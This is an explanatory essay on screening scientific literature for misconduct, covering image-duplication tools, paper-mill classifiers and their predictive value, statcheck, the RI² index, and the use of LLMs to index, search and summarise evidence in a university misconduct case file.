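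Aquarius and colleagues accept that mistakes and misconduct are hard to tell apart in a single case, but consider it unlikely that so many problems across so many institutions were all innocent. They therefore treat every problematic article as potential misconduct that needs investigation. The number of problems is a fair reason to investigate, but it can't support a finding against any one author, because most of the problems could be innocent even if some are not.

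The committee also has to identify who did it, and an author list doesn't show who assembled a figure. Retraction Watch's *Widespread image reuse, manipulation uncovered in animal studies of brain injury* (2025) mentions a Chinese investigation in which one paper's authors blamed outsourcing. If that was true, the investigators would need to find out who hired the outside firm and what that person knew about its work.

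Whether the paper's result depends on the image is a separate question. In three of ASM's difficult cases the editors asked for new experiments, and in three more they allowed authors to present data from replicate experiments. A successful repeat is good evidence that the result holds, but it doesn't show how the wrong image got into the first version, since an author can falsify an image of an effect that turns out to be real.

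Investigators have long had tools for examining images already under suspicion. *Towards a Systematic Screening Tool for Quality Assurance and Semiautomatic Fraud Detection* (Koppers, Wormer and Ickstadt, 2016) describes the "forensic droplets" that the US Office of Research Integrity offers for this purpose. The droplets produce processed images for a person to examine, but do not rank images or estimate the probability of manipulation.

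### Guidance for journals, and the work it requires

Hosseini and Resnik (2025), in *Guidance needed for using artificial intelligence to screen journal submissions for misconduct*, recommend that people carefully review every case of suspected misconduct that an AI tool identifies. They want journals to use only well-tested, reliable tools and to give authors a chance to respond before telling their institutions. They also recommend that journals screen all relevant submissions rather than a random or hand-picked selection, and tell authors in advance how they define misconduct, what tools they use and how they handle suspected cases.

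Human review is feasible at the scale of a large publisher. At 4.4 minutes each, AACR's 1,367 manuscripts would have taken about 100 hours over 17 months. Resolving the problems takes longer: ASM staff spent an average of 1.5 hours on each concern before publication. They had 410 concerns, including spliced and unevenly enhanced images found with other tools, which comes to about 615 hours, or roughly four months of full-time work. A duplication took about 14 emails on average and as many as 42. A small journal run by volunteers would struggle with this workload.

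Chaturvedi and colleagues argue that screening saves time overall, because a concern can take up to 10 hours to resolve after publication. But screening saves that time only if someone would otherwise have raised the concern. In the brain-injury study, 231 of the 243 problematic papers had attracted no notice before the researchers looked, so without screening many journals would have spent no time on them. The better argument for screening is that readers get a more accurate paper.

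Reviewing every flag is much harder for the published literature as a whole. Acuna and colleagues reviewed 3,714 of their 30,870 matches, about 12%, and all three of them looked at only 1,055. A stricter threshold would have shortened the list, but their program was already discarding most of the true matches.

Screening every relevant submission on arrival would also take a lot of staff time. ASM receives nearly 17,500 submissions a year and accepts about 6,300. If duplications are as common in rejected papers as in accepted ones, staff would have nearly three times as many to resolve as if they screened only accepted papers, and many would be in papers that the journals would reject anyway. ASM now screens at the revision or resubmission stage, which seems a reasonable reading of the guidance because every author who reaches that stage gets the same treatment.

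The requirement for well-tested tools is hard to meet. Both trials were reported by the publishers that ran them, and neither measured what the software missed. Aquarius and colleagues found some duplications only by eye. They also report that Imagetwin can find a duplication in a high-resolution copy of a figure but not in the full PDF, or the reverse, and that its algorithm changed during their project. A journal could test each new version on a set of manuscripts with known duplications, which would at least show whether an update had made detection worse.

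The risk of giving authors the first chance to respond is that it warns a dishonest author before the university has secured the records. It is still the better approach, given how many queries journals send. AACR's nine journals sent 207 in 17 months, while all the institutions under the US rule reported 124 inquiries for 2023. If journals forwarded every match, universities would spend most of their effort on placeholder images and misfiled controls. A journal can reduce the risk by asking for the original files in its first message, with a short deadline, and by keeping a copy of everything the author sends.

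A journal should keep a record of the cases it settles, as the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) does. Once an author has supplied a correct figure and a plausible excuse, the journal can publish the paper without deciding whether the excuse was true. A second or third misplaced panel from the same laboratory would make the excuse less plausible, but an editor would notice this only if they knew about the first one.

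## Paper-mill classifiers and integrity rankings

A paper mill is a business that produces scientific manuscripts, often with invented data, and sells places on their author lists. An editor who sees only one manuscript may notice nothing wrong, because the signs tend to appear when someone compares many from the same mill. Researchers have trained classifiers to find papers that resemble known mill products. These classifiers can lead editors to fraud they would otherwise miss, but the results become much less reliable when someone adds up flagged papers to rank authors.

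Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) write in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* that paper mills probably use templates, with ready-made sentences in which only the specialist terms change. Some mills submit one manuscript to several journals at once, and some may bribe editors. The researchers cite estimates that suspected mill papers number more than 400,000 over the past 20 years and make up about 3% of all papers in biology and medicine. After buying Hindawi, the publisher Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill papers in two years and closed 19 journals.

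### A classifier for cancer papers

Scancar and colleagues trained BERT, a fairly small language model from 2018, to sort cancer papers by their titles and abstracts. Their examples of mill products were 2,202 retracted papers tagged "paper mill" in the Retraction Watch database. Because nobody can certify thousands of papers as honest, they chose 2,202 comparison papers from places where they expected little fraud: four elite journals including *Cell*, institutions in Sweden, Finland and Norway, and highly cited work from Taiwan. Only 101 of the comparison papers came from Chinese institutions, all in the elite journals.

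The program scores each sentence and averages the scores for a paper. The researchers set the threshold to keep false positives low, then tested the program on papers it had not seen:

| Test set | Mill papers caught | Controls wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraction Watch papers and controls | 239 of 276 (87%) | 12 of 275 (4.4%) | 91% |
| Papers listed by image-integrity volunteers, and controls | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) | 27 of 3,100 (0.9%) | 93% |

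The researchers then ran the classifier on 2,647,471 cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024. It flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87%. The flagged share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. The classifier flagged 36% of papers from Chinese institutions and 2% of papers from American ones.

Scancar and colleagues call this a statistical screen, not an attribution of misconduct. A flagged paper may come from a mill or contain some other kind of misconduct. It may also be honest work that a mill copied or that drew on mill papers, or the program may have made a mistake. BERT does not show which features produced a score, so neither the researchers nor the flagged authors can tell which explanation applies. The training labels are also uncertain, because the "paper mill" tag is based on how Retraction Watch's staff interpreted a publisher's notice.

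Some coverage was less cautious. EMJ's *10% of Cancer Research May be Fake* explained that flagged papers are not automatically fraudulent, but only below the headline. OncLive's *Concerns escalate with the fundamental integrity of scientific peer reviewed literature* referred to a growing percentage of manuscripts "identified as fraudulent".

The share of papers flagged isn't the share that came from mills, even on average. If mills produced a share p of the literature, and the program wrongly flags a share f of honest papers, then

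share flagged = 0.87p + f(1 − p).

The program flagged 9.87% of cancer papers. A false positive rate of 4% implies that about 7% came from mills, and a rate of 1% implies about 10%. But both rates come from tests on papers from elite journals and Nordic institutions, and an ordinary paper from a busy hospital might look more like a template than those do. If the program wrongly flagged 9% of ordinary honest papers, the same total would imply that only about 1% of the literature came from mills.

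The program flagged 72% of 873 papers in which earlier researchers had found wrong or unverifiable cell lines or gene sequences, although it had no access to that information. This is some evidence that the flags are meaningful, but these errors also occur in honest work, so the result can't provide the missing false positive rate.

The high figure for China could mean that the program detects Chinese scientific English rather than mills. Scancar and colleagues accept that some risk of this remains, but they argue that a program that simply flagged Chinese prose would not miss so many Chinese papers. Of the mill papers that the program missed (the false negatives), 90% had first authors in China, compared with 47% of the papers in the two test sets combined.

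This reassurance seems weak. Only mill papers can be false negatives, and half of the combined test set consists of controls, mostly from other countries. If nearly all the Chinese papers were in the mill half, then about nine in ten mill papers were Chinese, and one would expect Chinese papers to make up about 90% of the misses anyway. Settling the question would require running the program on many ordinary Chinese papers known to be honest. The researchers themselves suggest checking a larger and more varied set of Chinese papers.

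### What one flag is worth

Suppose a publisher screens 10,000 papers, 2% of which come from mills, using a tool that catches 90% of mill papers and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. The tool flags 180 of the 200 mill papers and 490 of the 9,800 honest papers. Its predictive value is therefore 180/670, or 27%. The vendor could truthfully advertise that the tool catches 90% of mill papers, even though nearly three-quarters of the papers it flags are honest.

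For a base rate b, a share s of bad papers caught and a false positive rate f, the general formula is

predictive value = sb / [sb + f(1 − b)].

Scancar and colleagues did this calculation for their own program. Assuming that 10% of cancer papers come from mills, they put the predictive value at about 0.7, so that around 30% of flagged papers would be false positives. The result depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can check, as the formula shows when one varies the base rate and the false positive rate:

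| Share of papers from mills | Predictive value if 4% of honest papers are flagged | Predictive value if 1% of honest papers are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 40% | 73% |
| 10% | 71% | 91% |

The same program could therefore be right about most of its flags in one field and wrong about most of them in another. Gastric cancer and end-of-life care are plausible examples, since the program flagged 22% of papers on gastric cancer and under 2% in the category that includes end-of-life care.

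### Why counting flags is unfair to individuals

A university that audits the researchers with the most flags may single out honest people who have published many papers. If the false positive rate is 5% and errors are independent, an honest researcher with n papers has a 1 − 0.95ⁿ chance of getting at least one flag. For 40 papers, that chance is 87%, and the expected number of false flags is two.

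The count therefore ranks authors partly by how much they publish. An honest author with 100 papers will average five flags. If the tool catches 90% of mill papers, an author with five papers, two of them bought from a mill, will average about two flags, so the audit would start with the honest author.

Dividing flags by papers removes this problem, but a single false flag then gives an author with few papers a high rate. Among 1,000 honest authors with two papers each, about 95 will have one paper flagged by chance, giving them a rate of 50%, and two or three will have a rate of 100%. Someone who bought five of their 20 papers will have a rate of about 26% on average, and will usually rank below all of these honest authors. Statisticians can reduce the effect by pulling the rates of people with few papers towards the average, but then a committee can learn very little about those people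 from the ranking.

The tool's errors on one author's papers are also unlikely to be independent, because authors tend to repeat subjects and phrases. In the extreme case, the tool would misjudge 5% of honest authors on all their papers and the rest on none. Fewer honest authors would be flagged than if the errors were independent, but those who were flagged would seem to have a damning record. If a committee treated 40 such flags as 40 separate pieces of evidence, it would count the same error 40 times.

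As with the copied images in brain-injury studies, a pattern across a group can't support a finding against one author. If 36% of a country's papers are flagged, its research ministry has good reason to look into what its universities reward. But most of the country's papers are not flagged, and an author's nationality is not evidence of misconduct.

As with AI-text detectors, a flag isn't proof of misconduct, even when the classifier's predictive value is high. If 70% of flagged papers come from mills, a committee that relied on that figure would find against all 1,000 flagged authors in a pool, knowing that about 300 were innocent and without having examined any author's conduct.

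Legal theorists call such a figure naked statistical evidence, and many of them think it can't justify a verdict on its own, though they disagree about why. In practice, misconduct committees can also ask for the laboratory notebooks. A genuine experiment usually leaves raw files and receipts for materials, and the purchase of a paper may leave an invoice. Even proof that a mill wrote the paper would not show which of its authors knew.

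### 50,000 automated reports on psychology papers

In 2016, Chris Hartgerink, a doctoral student at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, published machine results about tens of thousands of identifiable papers. He used statcheck, a program that finds statistical results in a paper's text, recalculates each p-value from the test statistic and its degrees of freedom (roughly, how much independent data went into the test), and compares it with the p-value in the paper. For example, if a paper reports "F(1,23) = 4.5, p = .23", the program calculates p as about .045. This mismatch changes whether the result counts as significant at the usual level of .05.

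Hartgerink ran statcheck, a program that detects statistical reporting errors, on 50,845 papers. He posted the results on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research, even when the program had found no errors. According to Retraction Watch's *Here’s why more than 50,000 psychology studies*, his earlier research suggested that about half of psychology papers contained at least one such error, and that one in eight had an error affecting a statistical conclusion. Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist at Oxford, was irritated to receive an email about a PubPeer comment on her paper when the comment reported no errors. She said she could accept the process if the program were right 99% of the time, but not if it were right 90% of the time.

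In *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, the psychologist Thomas Schmidt (2016) describes checking STATCHECK's reports on two of his own papers. In the first paper, the program read 86 of 98 tests and flagged 18, of which four were real mistakes and 14 were false alarms. In the second, it flagged 17, of which 16 were false alarms and one was a possible mistake.

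Most of the false alarms came from the way psychologists report one statistical correction. When researchers measure the same people repeatedly, the standard test can make a result look more significant than it is. A common correction shrinks the degrees of freedom, which raises the p-value, but psychologists usually print the original degrees of freedom beside the corrected p-value. Statcheck recalculated the p-value from the original degrees of freedom and reported a mismatch. In one case, Schmidt's paper gave p = .017 and the program calculated .003. Statcheck would have passed an author who had wrongly left out the correction. The errors clustered, as described above, because one person's habitual good practice produced a whole page of flags.

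Schmidt also objected to posting the reports on PubPeer. The site was known for exposing forged data, so authors couldn't tell whether they had received a friendly reminder about typing errors or an accusation of misconduct. Each report ended with a warning that someone had to inspect the results by hand before drawing conclusions, but nobody had done so before posting them.

The executive board of the German Psychological Society took up these complaints in October 2016 in *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors*. It accepted that such programs can improve research, but wanted authors to be able to check and comment before anyone flagged their papers in public. It also wanted false positives removed at once, and noted that removing an entry from PubPeer was difficult.

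Hartgerink (2016), in *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society*, replied that authors received an email, could comment on the reports, and were in the best position to verify them. He conceded that the program made systematic errors, one of which had affected 151 papers, and said he was rescanning everything with a newer version so that he could post corrections. He also pointed to a team that had found real mistakes in its paper thanks to a report. One member of the team called it a "great service".

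In a separate letter under the same title, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016), who had developed and tested statcheck, made a stronger argument for publishing the reports. They knew of no correction that had resulted from their writing privately to authors about errors. They added that no diagnostic tool is completely accurate.

They had a point about private letters, since an author whose paper is already in print has little reason to reopen it. But a journal has more power before publication. PsychOpen, a psychology publisher, has run statcheck on accepted papers since 2017 and asks authors to fix inconsistencies before publication. *Psychological Science* and another journal made it part of peer review. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compares more than 7,000 articles from these two journals and two similar ones. Inconsistencies fell much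 more steeply at the journals that used statcheck. Four journals are a small sample and nobody assigned the tool at random, so the evidence is only suggestive. Still, authors fixed their errors without being publicly accused, and an author whose flagged p-value was correct could explain it to an editor first.

Statcheck's accuracy is disputed. In *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), it caught between 85.3% and 100% of inconsistencies and correctly passed between 96.0% and 100% of consistent results, depending on the settings. At the 96.0% rate, a paper with 50 correct results would average two false alarms. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested 187 short strings of text and found that the program ignored results with slightly unusual formatting, such as a semicolon in place of a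 comma, and treated some other statistics as chi-square tests. He cites a reanalysis by Schmidt in which statcheck caught only 52% of errors. Much of the disagreement is probably about whether to count the results that statcheck never reads. If it reports no errors, that may only be because it couldn't read the paper.

### Error-checkers built on language models

LLMs can look for a wider range of mistakes than statcheck, including wrong units and faulty arithmetic in ordinary prose. Interest in using them this way grew in late 2024, after readers found that a much-publicised study of flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils had miscalculated a safety limit by a factor of ten. An LLM could find the error in seconds. *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers*, by Elizabeth Gibney (*Nature*, March 2025), describes two resulting projects.

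The Black Spatula Project, an open-source volunteer effort, had analysed about 500 papers. It contacted the authors privately and did not publish the alleged errors. One of its coordinators said about 10% of the alleged errors were false positives. YesNoError, funded by its own cryptocurrency, said it had analysed more than 37,000 papers in two months. It listed flagged papers on a public website, in many cases before anyone had checked them. Nick Brown, who studies research integrity, checked 40 of the flagged papers and found 14 false positives. In one kind of false alarm, the program flagged a figure as missing when it was in the paper.

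These numbers are shares of flags that were wrong, so neither is a false positive rate in the sense used above. They also don't count the errors that the programs missed. LLMs have improved a lot since early 2025 and may well raise fewer false alarms now. But YesNoError published first and left the checking until later, which is what had caused most of the trouble in the statcheck project.

### The Research Integrity Risk Index

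The Research Integrity Risk Index (RI²) applies a formula to whole universities. In *Gaming the Metrics?* (2025), Lokman Meho, the librarian of the American University of Beirut, started with universities whose output had grown by more than 140% in five years, when the global average was 28%. He picked out 18 where the share of papers with a first or corresponding author from the university had fallen sharply, which may be a sign that a university is collecting affiliations rather than doing more research. He then built the index to look for related risks worldwide.

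The original version had two indicators. One is r, the number of a university's articles from 2022 and 2023 that journals have retracted, per 1,000 articles. The other is d, the share of its articles in journals that the databases Scopus or Web of Science later dropped for ethical or quality problems. The formula rescales each indicator so that the lowest university in a reference group gets 0 and the highest gets 1, then takes the average:

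RI² = ½ × [(r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min) + (d − d_min)/(d_max − d_min)].

The reference group is the 1,000 universities that publish the most. The cut-offs for the five tiers, as they stood in June 2025 in Wikipedia's *Research Integrity Risk Index*, were:

| Tier | Score | Position in the reference group |
|---|---|---|
| Red flag | 0.2513 or more | Top 5% |
| High risk | 0.1757 to 0.2513 | Next 5% |
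| Watch list | 0.0989 to 0.1757 | Next 15% |
| Normal variation | 0.0491 to 0.0989 | Next 25% |
| Low risk | Below 0.0491 | Bottom half |

Because the tiers are based on percentiles, about 50 of the 1,000 universities get a red flag regardless of how the group as a whole behaves. A university could halve its retractions and still keep its red flag if the others did the same.

Retractions are also a flawed measure of integrity, because they depend on journals investigating. A university whose researchers publish in journals that investigate may look worse than one whose researchers publish in journals that don't. By June 2025, journals had retracted 10,579 articles from 2022 but only 2,897 from 2023. Delays in retraction and bulk clean-ups like Wiley's seem likelier explanations for the drop than a sudden improvement in researchers' conduct. Retraction rates also vary by subject. Meho gives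 worldwide rates of 9.3 per 1,000 articles in mathematics and 0.2 in the arts and humanities. The other indicator has a similar weakness, since it counts a journal that a database dropped for poor editing the same way as one that sold space to paper mills.

Critics have made related complaints. Akkawi, in *Rethinking the RI² Index*, objects that the score rests on only two indicators. A group led by Iqhrammullah published a rebuttal on behalf of Indonesian universities, *Flawed Metrics, Damaging Outcomes*, which Meho includes in his own list of coverage. Although the formula treats every university alike, Meho is not a disinterested party, since he used his own university as one of four regional benchmarks for good performance.

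Meho has responded partly by changing the index. Meho's *From Risk to Resilience* (2025) lists self-citation as a third indicator and describes a planned fourth, based on retracted papers whose first or corresponding author belongs to the university. By March 2026, according to a later version of Wikipedia's article, the index adjusted all three indicators for field and capped extreme values. These changes are improvements, but they also mean that a university could move between tiers without changing its conduct.

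His other answer concerns the index's purpose, which the American University of Beirut describes on the index's official page as "diagnostic, not punitive." The university says a red flag is a signal to investigate, not an accusation of misconduct. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, reports Meho's view that the index can expose weaknesses that ordinary rankings miss, such as pressure on staff to inflate their publication numbers. Since those rankings reward sheer output, this is a reasonable case for having some measure that counts against inflated output.

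The index doesn't measure research quality, but readers sometimes treat it as if it did. Laura Hassink, who manages journals at the publisher Elsevier, wrote that India topped the index's list of high-risk institutions "with dubious research quality" (Hassink, in *Strengthening the three pillars of scientific research integrity*). Retraction counts alone can also lead to penalties. India's official university ranking has deducted marks for retracted papers since 2025, and Hindustan Times' *Why is the NIRF Ranking 2026 taking longer?* reports that officials were considering whether to bar repeat offenders from future rankings.

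A red flag may be a fair reason for a university's governors to commission an audit, but it would be a poor reason for a funding panel to mark down an applicant who works there. Even at a university with ten retractions per 1,000 articles, over four times the world average of 2.2, 99% of articles have not been retracted. The panel has the applicant's own work, which is much better evidence. Under EU law, a score about an individual can itself count as an automated decision if others rely on it heavily, but the index scores institutions.

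### The case for screening anyway

Screening is useful despite these problems. In the example with 10,000 papers, an editor who picked papers at random would have to examine 50 on average to find one from a mill, while an editor who examined only flagged papers would have to examine fewer than four. A predictive value of 27% does not prove that a flagged paper came from a mill, but it is very helpful for deciding which papers to examine, particularly when the next step is a request for raw data rather than an allegation.

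A second check can make flags much more reliable. Suppose the publisher runs a different test with the same error rates on the 670 flagged papers, such as a search for wrong gene sequences. If the errors of the two tests are independent, both would flag about 162 mill papers and 25 honest ones, for a predictive value of 87%. However, requiring both flags would miss 38 of the 200 mill papers. Two classifiers trained on the same retractions would help much less, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. Vicario (2026), in *Advancing research integrity in 2025*, reports that the publisher Frontiers added two commercial paper-mill detectors to its own checks in 2025 and aims never to rely on a single signal. She directs research integrity at Frontiers and gives no error rates.

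Individual complaints would not expose most mills. A complaint usually comes from someone who has noticed a problem in a particular paper. A mill's customers have good reason to keep quiet, and may never have met their co-authors. Scancar and colleagues mention one Russian mill that sold papers to more than 800 scholars at over 300 universities in at least 39 countries. No single university could have seen that pattern from its own few, slightly odd papers.

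Screening may also deter people from buying papers. Times Higher Education's *Compliance ‘more important than education’ on research ethics* (2026) reports that the likelihood of investigation and the severity of punishment most influence whether experienced academics risk dubious research. Buyers have little to fear if they expect to be caught only when an alert reader notices a problem. But paper mills can adapt to screening, and Scancar and colleagues have kept their model and code private to avoid helping them.

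Three journals from a major publisher now use the program on cancer manuscripts. Editors make the final decisions with the help of other tools, and never reject a submission because of the program alone. They don't tell authors about a flag because they fear mills would change their templates. This secrecy is hard to reconcile with Hosseini and Resnik's advice that journals should tell authors what tools they use. A reasonable compromise would be to announce that the journal screens for mill papers, keep the program's details private, and base any rejection on evidence that the author can see and answer, such as a gene sequence that doesn't match its label.

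Even if only one in a hundred of the program's 261,245 flags led to an allegation, there would be about 2,600 allegations, roughly 20 times the number of inquiries that institutions under the US rule reported for 2023. Journals should therefore query authors first, as with copied images, and refer cases to universities only when an author can't supply the data or supplies something false.

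## Organising a misconduct case file with AI

When a university opens a misconduct case, it may have to secure everything on a laboratory's server. An LLM can help a committee organise and search this material by numbering the files, putting events in order and finding passages relevant to each question. But some of this work requires judgement, and a committee can delegate that judgement without noticing, for example by letting a program select which emails go unread.

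In an invented case, a paper reports that a compound shrinks liver tumours in mice. The complainant, a former colleague of the lead scientist, disputes three figures. Figure 2 is a protein blot, an image whose dark bands show how much of a protein each sample contains, and two of the bands look like copies. Figure 4 charts tumour growth in eight mice, although the laboratory treated ten. Figure 5 is a bar chart whose values don't match the laboratory's spreadsheet. The complainant says the lead scientist, now the respondent, changed all three figures the night before submission. The respondent says the complainant assembled them. The committee has interviewed both people, and the university has secured 12,000 files and emails, which would take 200 hours to read at one minute each.

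Official guidance barely covers using AI to organise a misconduct case file. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) lists 22 guidance documents, and only one, the August 2026 guidance on generative AI, has AI in its title. ORI's summary of that document doesn't mention using AI to organise evidence. ORI's 2026 guidance on interviews, confidentiality and the institutional record doesn't mention AI.

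The UK Research Integrity Office's *Detailed template procedure for investigating breaches of research integrity* (2025) lets the person in charge of a case use "tools or computer software" to assess plagiarism, data manipulation and fabrication, but that passage doesn't mention AI. The office's AI guide, announced in its *Embracing AI with integrity* (2025), is for researchers and is explicitly not a substitute for guidance on misconduct procedures. Committees therefore have to work out from the general rules how they may use AI.

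### The index and the timeline

The program first lists all 12,000 items, with a number, date, author, location and short description for each. It also looks for duplicates by computing a hash of each file's entire contents. A hash is a short string of characters, and identical files have identical hashes. Suppose this leaves 8,000 distinct documents. Staff can check that the groups of copies add up to 12,000 and open a sample of them.

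The program should group copies rather than delete them. If both scientists had the same version of Figure 2 on their laptops, that is evidence that both had seen it. Near duplicates need even more care. In most document searches it is safe to hide a file that is 99% the same as another, but two versions of Figure 2 that differ in one band may be the best evidence in the case.

The Office of Research Integrity's *Research Records* (2025) recommends that copies keep the original file structure and metadata, which show who created or changed a file and when. Moving a file can alter its dates, so the AI program should work only on a copy.

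The university needs both an inventory of everything it secured and an index of what the committee considered or relied on. The Office of Research Integrity's *Institutional Record Best Practices* (2026) advises starting the index when the proceeding begins. Its sample index uses neutral descriptions, such as "Western blot files", and identifies an email only by its date, sender and recipient. An LLM might instead write "email in which respondent admits changing Figure 2", which gives the committee a conclusion before any member has read the email.

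The same problem arises with the timeline, a list of dated events that each link to a numbered file. It might show that someone saved Figure 2 from the respondent's account at 23:14 on the night before submission. Staff should check important dates against the original metadata, because a backup may have reset them or a computer may have been in another time zone. An LLM can also misread "last Tuesday" in an email or confuse two people with the same first name. The entry for Figure 2 should read "file saved from respondent's account", not "respondent altered Figure 2", because someone else may have used the account and saving a file doesn't necessarily change the image.

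### The interviews

The US rule requires institutions to record and transcribe every interview in an investigation. The Office of Research Integrity's *Interviews* (2026) accepts that software may do the transcribing, and suggests preparing a list of technical terms to help it. Speakers should identify themselves at the start, and each exhibit needs a number that speakers use whenever they refer to it.

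Small transcription errors can do the most damage. "I did adjust the contrast" and "I didn't adjust the contrast" sound alike on a poor recording, and a program that attributes a sentence to the wrong speaker can make it look as if someone confessed who didn't. Someone should check at least every passage the committee may quote against the recording.

The interviewee then gets the transcript for correction. The Office of Research Integrity limits corrections to transcription errors, so interviewees should not add, change or delete a statement. A program that tidies up hesitations and grammar makes changes that the interviewee shouldn't make either.

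For UK investigations, *Managing Research Misconduct Investigations* (Sainsbury, 2024) recommends agreeing at the outset how to record a meeting, making any recording centrally and sharing it afterwards. A panel member who runs a personal AI note-taker without telling the others would not be following this advice. Sainsbury also recommends limiting notes to facts and what people agreed, leaving out opinions and feelings. An AI summary that calls the respondent "evasive" does not meet this standard, because it contains a judgement about her credibility that the panel should make.

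Summaries can also be wrong or incomplete. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) studies a close parallel to misconduct interviews, the recorded questioning of witnesses before trial. It assumes that LLMs will sometimes invent content, and focuses on showing a human reviewer which claims lack support and what the summary left out. A committee could use a summary to find its place in a long interview, but it should take its evidence from the transcript.

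### Searching for evidence on each element

The committee has to decide, among other things, whether someone falsified each figure, who did so and in what state of mind. The program can run a separate search for each question and rank the documents by relevance. It should also search for the respondent's explanations, because a search for "evidence that she knew" could easily miss a note in which she asks a technician to repeat the blot.

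Lawyers have used similar methods for years, because a large lawsuit can involve millions of documents. In technology-assisted review, lawyers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a program learns from those choices to rank the rest. The lawyers then read in ranked order until they find little more of use. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) cites a 2011 article by Grossman and Cormack with the claim in its title that technology-assisted review can be more effective and efficient than exhaustive manual review. Manual review is an imperfect standard too, because people miss things even when they read every document.

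Someone has to choose where to stop reading. Lawyers test that choice by estimating recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found. To do this, they count the relevant documents in a random sample of the discarded documents.

Suppose staff read the 1,000 highest-ranked documents in the invented case and find 300 relevant ones. They then read 350 of the other 7,000, chosen at random, and find five more. Five in 350 is about 1.4%, which suggests that the discarded pile contains about 100 relevant documents. The estimated recall is

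recall = 300 / (300 + 100) = 75%.

The estimate is rough because it depends on only five documents. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 33 to 230 relevant documents in the pile, so recall could be from 57% to 90%.

Finding no relevant documents in a random sample wouldn't prove that the pile contained none. After n random checks without a hit, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of relevant documents in the pile is about 3/n. For a sample of 350 from a pile of 7,000, that allows for up to about 60 relevant documents. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), a paper on auditing this kind of search, cites a 1983 medical article on the problem, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?"

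For the literature review *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a model screened papers for relevance, and the researchers sampled 60 that it had rejected with medium confidence. They examined nine of these more closely, and none was relevant. They re-screened the remaining medium-confidence rejections anyway and found 12 papers that belonged in the review.

A second search with a different program can also help. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), all four screening workflows rejected a set of 209 records. A later run with GPT-5.4 kept 13 of them, and the researchers decided that two of those should have been read in full. Even when several searches agree, they may have missed something.

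At one minute per document, staff in the invented case would spend about 22 hours reading 1,350 documents, compared with 133 hours for all 8,000. This saves about 110 hours but leaves an estimated 95 relevant documents unread. That trade-off may be acceptable in a lawsuit with millions of documents, but it is harder to defend in a misconduct case, where one email can settle what the respondent knew. Recall gives that email the same weight as a routine message about mouse feed. A sensible compromise would be to read everything the two scientists wrote to each other in the weeks before submission, regardless of rank, and use the ranking for the rest.

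The cut-off also affects what enters the institutional record, which excludes secured material that the institution did not consider or rely on. The Office of Research Integrity asks only for a general description of that material, such as "forensic copy of respondent's hard drive". An email that the program ranked low and nobody read would therefore probably be left out, and the respondent would have no right to add it if she later contested a federal finding. The university must keep all the secured evidence for seven years, and the Office can ask for it, but someone would have to know that the email was worth looking for. The committee should therefore set the cut-off itself, then explain the choice and give the estimated recall in its report.

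### Listing the evidence on both sides

For each figure, the program can then list the passages that support the allegation and those that support the respondent. For Figure 4, these might include an email in which the complainant asks what happened to the other two mice, and a veterinary note that both had an infection before treatment began. Every entry needs a link to a numbered document and page, and someone has to open each link and read enough of the document to understand the passage.

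LLMs can cite sources that don't exist. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. This error is fairly easy to catch in a misconduct case, because the case file is a closed collection and staff can look up every entry number.

A real source that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) describes this as a common failure in legal writing by LLMs, and notes that a single unsupported statement can change an analysis while still sounding plausible. Giving the model documents to search reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. A study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in the research on deposition summaries, found that leading legal research tools with this feature hallucinated more than 17% of the time. That figure is at most a warning, because current tools may do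 better and searching one case file is a different task from searching the law.

A second AI system can help with the checking but can't replace it. Liu and colleagues tested five models on 1,300 short legal excerpts with planted errors. GPT-5, working in several steps with search tools, found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 55.0%. If both figures cover the same excerpts, about 41% of its alarms were correct. The newer models did better, but all five struggled with subtle errors.

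An accurate citation can still point to weak evidence. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that the test should be whether a source justifies the particular claim, since a blog post can't support the same legal conclusions as a binding statute. Likewise, a committee may give very different weight to an email from the night of submission and a recollection two years later, though both are evidence of what the respondent knew.

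The list becomes a judgement if the program scores the two sides, describes a witness as credible or puts the most suspicious items first. Even a count can mislead, because ten emails that repeat the complainant's accusation are still one accusation. Listing items by date avoids some of these problems. The university has the burden of proof, so the respondent doesn't need a long list to win.

Choosing passages is already a judgement, so there is no sharp line between organising a file and judging it. Committees have always let staff make these choices, but they can ask staff why they left out an email, whereas an LLM's explanation may not reflect how it made its choice. Letting an LLM choose passages is defensible if members can search the whole file themselves and do so when something seems to be missing.

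### Noting gaps

The last list covers what is missing from the file. In the invented case, it might include the original scan for one band in Figure 2, a week of emails from March, and an interview with the technician who weighed the mice. The interview matters most, because the committee has a duty to interview relevant witnesses.

LLMs seem to be much worse at noticing what is absent than at checking what is present. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), researchers removed facts from AI-written clinical notes and asked LLMs to find the omissions. The best configurations caught between 24.6% and 36.9% of them. Physicians in a comparable test, who didn't have the source document, caught about a quarter to a third. The result suggests that asking an LLM "is anything missing?" would not be enough to find the gaps in a misconduct case file, although case files differ from clinical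 notes.

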